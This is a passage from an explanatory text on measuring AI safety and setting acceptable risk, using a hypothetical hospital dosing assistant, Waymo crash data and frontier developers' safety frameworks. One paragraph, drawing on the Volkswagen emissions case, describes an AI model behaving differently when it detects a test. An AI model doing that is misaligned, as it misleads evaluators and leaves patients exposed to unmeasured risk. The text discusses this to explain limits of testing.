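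The crane estimate is also easier to check than the dam estimate. A company with 1,000 such cranes should expect about ten deaths a year, so it would soon notice if the true figure were thirty. If the engineers were wrong about the dam and the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected harm would be a hundred times higher than they estimated, at one death a year. But the dam would still have a 99.5% chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster, so its record would probably look the same as if they had been right.

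Some pairs of systems can be ranked without any weights. One system is safer than another if, at every level of severity, it has a lower chance of causing harm at least that bad. If version 4 of the assistant injures ten patients and kills two of them, while version 5 injures six and kills one, version 5 is safer no matter how much weight a death is given. The crane and the dam cannot be ranked this way, because the crane is more likely to kill at least one person, but only the dam can kill two or more.

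*Science of Safe AI* notes that safety "is not always a scalar", meaning a single number, and calls for methods that can reason with partial orders, which are rankings that leave some pairs unranked. A developer can still score every system on one scale by choosing weights for different aspects of safety, but some of the rankings will then depend on those weights rather than on the systems.

### What a clean test record shows

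So far the probabilities have been given. In practice someone has to estimate them, usually from a limited number of tests.

Suppose the supplier runs version 6 of the assistant on 10,000 test cases and the pharmacists who check the drafts find none that are dangerous. The true rate of dangerous drafts could be zero, but it could also be a little higher, with the supplier having been lucky. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 10,000 clean drafts in a row is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the rate at which a run this clean would happen only one time in twenty:

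(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

10,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/10,000.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. With any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such runs of 10,000 tests would include at least one failure. The bound doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 3 in 10,000.

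The hospital drafts a million doses a year, so it can't rule out 300 dangerous drafts. If pharmacists catch 90% of them, 30 reach the wards. If one in ten of those injures a patient, as assumed earlier, that means three injuries a year, which is below the board's limit of ten.

The other two numbers in this calculation are also estimates. Suppose the hospital tested its pharmacists by planting 50 dangerous drafts, and they caught 45. With a sample that small, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from about 78% to 97%. At 78%, 66 dangerous drafts get through. If one in four of those causes injury instead of one in ten, 16 or 17 patients are injured, which exceeds the hospital's limit. This outcome is unlikely because it assumes a pessimistic value for all three numbers at once, but a board that saw only "zero failures in 10,000 tests" would not have known it was possible.

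Tighter bounds require a lot of testing. The supplier needs 30,000 tests without a dangerous draft to lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to check each draft, the checking takes 1,000 hours. A single dangerous draft among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the supplier would need more tests to lower it again.

The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the supplier made its 10,000 cases by taking 100 patient records and rewording each one 100 times. If the assistant's mistakes come mostly from the patient's condition and rarely from the wording, the effective number of tests is closer to 100. The upper bound is then about 3 in 100, which would allow 30,000 dangerous drafts a year.

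### Four claims to keep apart

A supplier whose system has shown no failures in testing can make safety claims of very different strength, and a salesperson may mix them in a single sentence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be true while patients are still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw a failure | A full record of the drafts, and checkers who can recognise a dangerous one | The checkers looked at few drafts or missed the bad ones |
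| The system passed the test | A pass mark fixed in advance, and correct scoring | The test was easy or covered the wrong cases |
| Failures will be rare in use | Enough independent tests on cases like those in use, the same version of the system, and checks after release | "Rare" still means many injuries when the hospital drafts a million doses |
| Failure is impossible | A proof, or a design that cannot produce the dangerous output, with every assumption stated | The proof covers one kind of failure and the patient suffers another |

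Most of the difficulty in measuring safety is that a system can pass its tests and still fail too often in use. Suppose the test cases included no patients on dialysis, who make up 2% of the hospital's real patients and need unusual doses. The tests then gave no direct information about 20,000 drafts a year. If one in 100 of those drafts is dangerous, the hospital gets an additional 200 dangerous drafts a year, and running another 10,000 tests on the original mix of patients would not reveal any of them. The supplier needs to compare its test cases with the hospital's records before it calculates a bound, and the hospital needs to repeat that comparison when its patients change.

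A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem, because they measured only how the cars behaved in the laboratory.

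An AI model could do the same without anyone planning it. If the supplier's test cases all have tidy records and invented names, the model might treat them differently from a real patient's messy file. The rule of three would then bound the model's failure rate in tests, but its failure rate on the wards would remain unknown. To estimate that rate, the hospital could have the assistant draft doses for real patients while doctors still prescribe by hand, and then compare the two. It can also check a random sample of drafts after the assistant goes live.

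*Science of Safe AI* notes that those later checks, made while the system is in operation, lack "ground truth", or known right answers. Nobody has marked the correct dose for a patient who arrived this morning. The hospital would have to pay a second pharmacist to work it out without seeing the draft.

All of these figures describe ordinary use. Someone who searches for inputs that make the assistant fail can find them far more often than they would come up by chance, so the failure rate under attack must be measured separately.

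### Safety integrity levels

Engineers were grading the reliability of safety equipment long before hospitals had AI assistants. The best-known scheme comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems first published in the late 1990s. The scheme has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each ten times stricter than the one before. A level applies to a particular safety function, such as shutting off a boiler when the pressure gets too high, and the limits on failure depend on whether the function acts occasionally or continuously.

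| Level | Occasional function: chance of failing when needed | Continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

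Suppose a boiler's pressure gets dangerously high once every two years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. The shut-off will have to act 5,000 times in those 10,000 years and may fail only once, so it needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The owner's limit is an input to the calculation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) trace such limits to Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems.

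Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many identical valves. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug produces the same error whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore recommends methods of specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, rather than requiring engineers to calculate its failure rate. The methods get stricter as the required safety integrity level rises, and following them in effect counts as evidence that the software will rarely fail.

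A reviewer cannot check a learned system such as the assistant line by line against a specification, because nobody wrote down a rule for each dose it might draft. When the assistant gets a dose wrong, no single line of code contains the mistake, and retraining the assistant to fix one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. *Science of Safe AI* adds that formal verification has serious trouble scaling to large systems, and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as formulas.

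Without evidence from the development process, the supplier has to rely on testing, and testing cannot show that a system meets these levels. The weakest requirement for a continuous function is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Under the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. The weakest requirement for SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten that to 34 years, provided that the copies met different situations and nobody updated the model in the meantime.

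It is also easy to use the wrong column of the table. The column for occasional functions is for equipment that acts about once a year or less, but the assistant drafts around 114 doses an hour. Someone who used that column anyway, counting each draft as an occasion on which the function was needed, would rate Version 6's upper bound of 3 dangerous drafts in 10,000 as SIL 3. At 114 doses an hour, that bound means one dangerous draft every 29 hours or so, more than 3,000 times too many for SIL 1. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that misusing terms for established safety properties can mislead others about what an AI system has achieved, as an advertisement for a "SIL 3 dosing assistant" could.

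Engineers can still use the levels for the simple parts around a learned system. The filter that checks each draft against a table of maximum doses is short enough to specify and review with the usual methods. The hospital could require a high level for the filter and none for the model. It would then know how far to rely on the filter to catch doses above the maximum, the only kind of error it detects.

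### Driverless taxis against human drivers

The best evidence of the model's own safety is a long record of use. Driverless taxis have one of the largest public records of this kind. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and one operator, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

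The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas. Waymo takes human crash rates from police reports and official mileage data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes per million miles regardless of who was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
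|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77% to 85% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% lower |

Waymo shows its 95% intervals only as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, treating the human rates as exact. Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier paper in a traffic safety journal, gives some intervals as numbers. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

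These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of crashes, not for doubts about whether the two sets of data are comparable. For example, about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. That 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may be wrong for these cities. The correction makes little difference here, because without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

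Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, took another approach to the same problem. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' self-driving cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded about a quarter, such as those in which the car had run over small debris or a human was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the rest to the police.

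That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments about what a reasonable person would report are subjective. But their method shares few assumptions with Waymo's correction, and it also finds a large difference.

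In 2024, the overall figure did not show how much results varied by city and type of crash, or how little evidence there was on cyclists. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. For crashes involving cyclists it was 19% higher, though that estimate is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later and larger count includes nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

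#### What the critics say

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymo cars. By the rule of three, having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles. The human rate in their data was about 0.022. At that rate, human drivers would average about one fatal crash over the same distance, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with its cars having more than twice the human rate of fatal crashes.

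Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving cars, told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that Waymo needs to drive a billion miles before anyone can judge its fatality rate. The arithmetic roughly supports him. Suppose Waymo's cars have half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers. Over 271 million miles, we would expect three fatal crashes instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Over a billion miles, we would expect 11 instead of 22, which is probably too large a difference to be luck. If the gap between Waymo and human drivers were larger, it would show up in fewer miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries.

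Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Waymo says neither its own data nor the human data include appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. As with the dialysis problem, more miles in Phoenix can't show how the cars would cope with a winter in Minneapolis.

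In a discussion on his newsletter, Koopman contrasts possible statistical gains with specific unsafe behaviours, such as putting schoolchildren in danger. A fleet could repeat the same mistake outside every school and still have a low crash rate if the mistake seldom led to a crash, but the company would need to fix it anyway.

Ordinary drivers may not be the right comparison, because they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and many of them drive old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive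 drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Crashes damaged only property 81% of the time when the car was empty, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so airbag deployments are a useful check, and they fell by about as much as injuries did.

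None of this applies to other companies, which don't publish comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen, since a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

Even for Waymo, the evidence supports only a comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a driverless fleet "safe", and Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to settle what level of safety is reasonable.

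#### Too much precision

In Austin, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's crash rate 3% above that of human drivers. The institute's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), gives 4%. Both note that the sample was small, but the difference hardly matters because Waymo had only two crashes there. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. It would have been more informative to report the two crashes and say they were too few for a comparison.

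A similar error made headlines in New York in July 2026. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported on a study by researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans. The study found that Waymo's cars had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison, but the figure came from only three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes in New York. Even if the New York rate were known exactly, three crashes would be consistent with a ratio from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the study couldn't show which group was more dangerous.

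*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three crashes, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. The Tesla killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would be 1 instead of 1.5. Researchers can't exclude it unless they also exclude the crashes in which New York's drivers were blameless, but the result is too fragile for a headline because it depends on a single crash.

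The researchers later retracted the comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data. The web page for Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging and says the cars must drive more miles in more conditions before anyone can draw definite conclusions.

Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes also rests on about three crashes, but it is much stronger evidence because average human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. The expected number at the for-hire rate in the New York study was two.

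## Setting the level of risk that counts as safe

Even if the hospital's board knew exactly how many patients the assistant would injure, it would still have to decide how many is too many. Risk comes in degrees, but the board can only decide whether to start using the assistant and, later, whether to keep using it. It could allow the assistant on only some wards, but would then face the same choice for each ward.

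The board should set its limit before it sees the results. Once the hospital has paid for the assistant and trained its staff, almost any injury rate may start to look acceptable.

### Fixed limits

The simplest limit is a number. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

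A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a plane for that long. Engineers can instead build up the figure from the plane's parts. If any one of three systems can land the plane, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion,

provided that nothing, such as a fire, can disable all three at once.

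Anyone can compare an estimate with a fixed limit, and a company that wants a looser limit has to ask for it openly. But the limit means little without its unit. Suppose the hospital treats 50,000 patients a year and gives each one 20 doses, and version 5 of the assistant kills one patient a year. That is one death per 1,000,000 doses, one per 50,000 patients, or one per hospital per year. By the nuclear figures, the first rate is on the edge of broadly acceptable, the second is somewhere in the middle, and the third is thousands of times too high.

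A strict limit can also be very expensive to check. Suppose the board decides that no more than one dangerous draft a year may get past the pharmacists, who catch 90% of them. The assistant's rate of dangerous drafts, p, then has to satisfy

1,000,000 × p × 1/10 ≤ 1,

so p can be at most 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 tests without a dangerous draft. At two minutes a draft, that is 10,000 hours of checking, or about a year's work for five pharmacists. The board's existing limit of ten injuries allows one dangerous draft in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 clean tests.

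These figures leave no margin for error. If the pharmacists catch only 78% of dangerous drafts, the low end of the hospital's estimate, the assistant must produce no more than one dangerous draft in 220,000, and the supplier needs 660,000 tests without a dangerous draft. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers often leave it out.

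A board that can't do that much testing can loosen its limit or add another independent check, as aircraft designers do. It shouldn't officially keep the strict limit but approve the assistant after only 10,000 tests.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives the hospital no reason to keep improving once it has met it. British nuclear operators whose risk falls between the two limits must therefore reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have let an employer skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

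Suppose an alarm on the hospital's pumps costs $50,000 a year and would prevent three of the ten injuries that version 4 causes. That is about $17,000 per injury, so the hospital should buy the alarm despite already meeting its limit. Having a second pharmacist recheck every draft would take about 33,000 hours a year, which costs about $2 million at $60 an hour. If the second pharmacist catches 90% of what the first one missed, this prevents nine injuries at about $220,000 each. Board members could reasonably disagree about whether to pay for the second check.

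ALARP leaves a lot of room for such arguments. Leveson objected that the person paying for a precaution may judge it differently from the person it protects. The hospital also knows its costs better than its patients do, and a poor hospital might call even the alarm impracticable.

The benefits of a safety measure may be harder to estimate than its costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. To judge whether that is disproportionate, someone would also have to estimate how much harm the monitoring prevents.

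### No worse than existing practice

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the best existing ones. The hospital could apply a simple version by accepting any assistant that injures no more than 25 patients per million doses, the rate for its doctors. The board would need good records of the doctors' injury rate, but it would not need a theory of how much risk is acceptable.

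The approach assumes that people were right to accept the old risk. Tingvall and Lie (2021), in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, argue that they were wrong to accept it on the roads. Medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces have predefined risk limits, which seem to apply where people are passively exposed to danger. Societies have traditionally treated road users as active participants who accept the current risk, but Tingvall and Lie think we should mostly see them as passive victims of the safety solutions that others provide. Similar limits for roads would require the risk to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

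Waymo cut serious crashes by 95%, a factor of 20, so a driverless taxi can be much safer than human drivers and still fall well short of such a limit. But a regulator that held only driverless taxis to the strict limit would keep the more dangerous drivers on the road.

Once version 5 is in use and injures six patients per million, the board should compare version 6 with version 5 rather than with doctors, because doctors no longer write most of the doses.

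### Marginal risk

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often rely on marginal risk. This is the difference between the risk with a system and the risk at some chosen baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk at the baseline

This is often the right thing to consider for a single decision. If every library already has a set of dangerous instructions, a developer that stops its chatbot from repeating them may prevent very little harm.

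The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find developers using human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose the supplier of the dosing assistant compares each version with the last one and accepts up to 10% more risk each time, in return for useful new features. Version 5 injures six patients per million doses, and

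6 × 1.1¹⁵ ≈ 25.

After 15 such updates, the assistant would injure as many patients as the doctors it replaced, though no single update looked alarming. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem across the industry. Companies that measure themselves against each other may all become more dangerous without anyone noticing. The hospital can guard against this by keeping a fixed limit alongside the comparison.

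### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers rarely state how much risk they accept. Instead, they set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic plans to keep filtering dangerous exchanges, controlling who can bypass the filters, and protecting the model from theft.

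In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model's release.

A developer can test for a capability before release, whereas nobody has the records needed to calculate how many AI-assisted attacks would succeed. But capability is only part of the risk. For attacks of one kind,

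expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

A more capable model mainly raises the chance that a criminal's attempt to cause harm succeeds. If twice as many criminals use the model, the expected harm doubles even though the model hasn't changed or crossed a new threshold.

It is also getting harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling out that level of capability was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

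### How developers' frameworks score

Twelve companies have published frameworks that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

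Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, and all the others scored below 10%.

| Developer | Harm it aims to prevent | Score on risk tolerance |
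|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% |

None of the twelve frameworks combined the severity of a harm with a probability. If a company wants to prevent thousands of deaths, readers can't tell from its framework whether it would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of them each year. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the companies' models, such as changes in attackers' capabilities.

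The scores measure only what companies write down. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, while a company could score well with thresholds so high that no risk would exceed them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. The overall ranking therefore deserves some caution, but anyone can check the finding about probabilities by reading the frameworks.

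### Changes in 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. In the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become more dangerous. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

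Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. But the policy has no numerical limit on catastrophic risk. For the weapons threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. That standard also compares risk with a baseline.

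GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It welcomes the new reports but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

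Other companies had already allowed for comparisons with other developers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not cover either of two equally dangerous models released together. If every company bases its decisions on what the others are doing, they may all accept a level of risk that none would have chosen alone. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

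OpenAI has also been revising its rules. In May 2026, it published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

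### A 50% chance of catastrophe

Some researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, use a limit that would horrify an aviation regulator. They call an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. At that limit, the expected number of deaths is at least

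0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 500 million.

They mean this definition to show how little they are asking for when they say that alignment is difficult, not to serve as a standard for approving products. They think developers are on course to build an AGI that kills everyone. They also require the AGI to be powerful enough to end the period in which other AI systems could destroy the world, because otherwise a system too weak to do anything would pass.

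They expect that anyone who got the risk down to 50% could easily get it much lower, and they compare the AGI to a randomised circuit that is right 51% of the time. The majority answer from 10,000 runs of such a circuit is right about 98% of the time. But this works because the errors are independent and a wrong answer does no damage. Nobody can take a majority vote over 10,000 AGIs if the first one kills a billion people. Perhaps the knowledge needed to reach 50% would take developers most of the way to a much lower risk, but that prediction about research doesn't justify deploying an AGI with a 50% risk.

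Taken literally, the definition would also pass an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people.

### Four levels of safety

Another informal proposal sorts whole technologies into four levels.

| Level | How safe the technology is | Usual rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | Ban it | The most dangerous pathogens |
| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals only | Commercial aircraft |
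| 3 | Safe unless the user is reckless or malicious | Open to most people, perhaps with a licence | Cars |
| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | No special rules | Objects that passengers may take on a plane |

The scale is meant to stop people from talking past each other. If AI is at level 2 or 3, one person may call it safe because experts can control it, while another calls it dangerous because a terrorist could misuse it, and both are right.

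The scale is less useful for setting a limit. It groups accidents with deliberate misuse, although a technology can be prone to one and not the other. It also can't give the dosing assistant a single level. The assistant might belong at level 2 if pharmacists checked every draft, but at level 1 if the supplier sold the same model to patients as a phone app. Cars count as fairly safe on this scale, even though road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so it is too imprecise for a board choosing between six injuries and ten.

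### Who decides and who bears the risk

In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit, but AI companies mostly set their own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision in most cases, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The people who gain most from a release can therefore decide how much danger everyone else should face. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments to seek outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

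ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to society's current values, but those values aren't expressed as numbers. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin et al., 2026) compares civilian and military safety standards and describes a gap between society's moral ideas and criteria that engineers can apply. For example, debris from an air-defence missile may fall on people who had no part in deciding to install the launcher. The paper adds that the public may not accept a system even if it meets its risk criterion. Public acceptance isn't enough either, since people may accept a risk only because nobody has told them about it.

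The hospital's board includes patients, which should help. But it could still make a bad decision if it looked only at the total number of injuries. Suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's 50,000 patients are on dialysis, and that the injuries fall as follows:

| Patients | Injuries a year with doctors | Injuries a year with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on dialysis | 1 | 5 |
| 49,000 others | 24 | 1 |
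| All 50,000 | 25 | 6 |

The assistant prevents 19 injuries a year overall, but it raises a dialysis patient's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Braun and colleagues report that Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen call this a "risk subsidy". A system can reduce overall risk and still behave unacceptably under particular conditions.

Six injuries are still much better than 25, but the total falls to two if doctors keep writing the doses for dialysis patients and the assistant writes the rest. The board would miss this third option if it saw only the bottom row of the table.

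The choice is harder if the hospital can't tell which patients are at risk. Suppose the extra injuries fall on people with undiagnosed kidney disease. The board then has to choose between sparing 23 patients and protecting four others. Some risk managers use a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a large enough reduction in one risk can make up for an increase in another. That principle would favour the assistant, while a cap on the risk to any one group might rule it out.

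A hospital can use both a limit on the total and a cap for each group, but it should choose the groups in advance. If it compared 200 groups using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, it would expect about ten false alarms even if the assistant made no group worse off.

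## Telling malfunction from harm that was designed or accepted

Suppose the board lets the assistant write doses for everyone, and the five injuries it expected among dialysis patients happen. One of the injured patients asks what went wrong. The supplier says that nothing did, because the assistant performed as the board had predicted in its table. The patient finds this absurd, since nobody wanted her to get an overdose.

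The supplier is thinking about the assistant's specification, the statement of what a system must do. The patient is thinking about what people meant to happen. Someone investigating the injury should ask about both:

- Did the system do what its specification required?
- Did anyone responsible for the system foresee the harm or intend it?

| | Nobody foresaw the harm | Somebody foresaw it and went ahead | Somebody wanted it |
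|---|---|---|---|
| **The system departed from its specification** | Malfunction | Known fault left in place | Sabotage |
| **The system met its specification** | Flawed specification | Accepted side effect | Intended harm |

A malfunction is generally behaviour that departs from a system's specification or design. Everything in the bottom row is designed harm, which results from the system doing what its specification requires. Sabotage usually involves an attacker, so it is also a security matter.

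Telling these cases apart matters because their remedies differ. Engineers can repair a malfunction by making the system meet its specification. If the specification is flawed, that repair won't help and may make the system do the wrong thing more reliably. If the harm was an accepted side effect, the people who accepted it need to reconsider that decision. If somebody wanted the harm, they have to justify it or stop causing it.

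To find out whether anyone foresaw a harm, an investigator needs documents from before it happened, such as risk assessments, complaints and emails. Afterwards, a manager facing a lawsuit has good reason to call a known side effect a glitch. One warning sign that the harm was not a glitch is that the number of injuries matches an internal forecast. Another is that people keep getting hurt at the same rate after the company fixes the supposed glitch.

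The board foresaw the dialysis injuries because it knew what kind of harm to expect, who was at risk and roughly how many of them would suffer it. It didn't need to know the victims' names. But just thinking that something might go wrong can't count as foreseeing it, because then people would foresee every harm.

### A fault in the software

Suppose the assistant's specification requires it to convert patients' weights from pounds to kilograms. A programmer forgets to do this for the scales on one ward. A patient there weighs 154 pounds, or about 70 kilograms, and needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram:

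correct dose = 5 × 70 = 350 milligrams

drafted dose = 5 × 154 = 770 milligrams.

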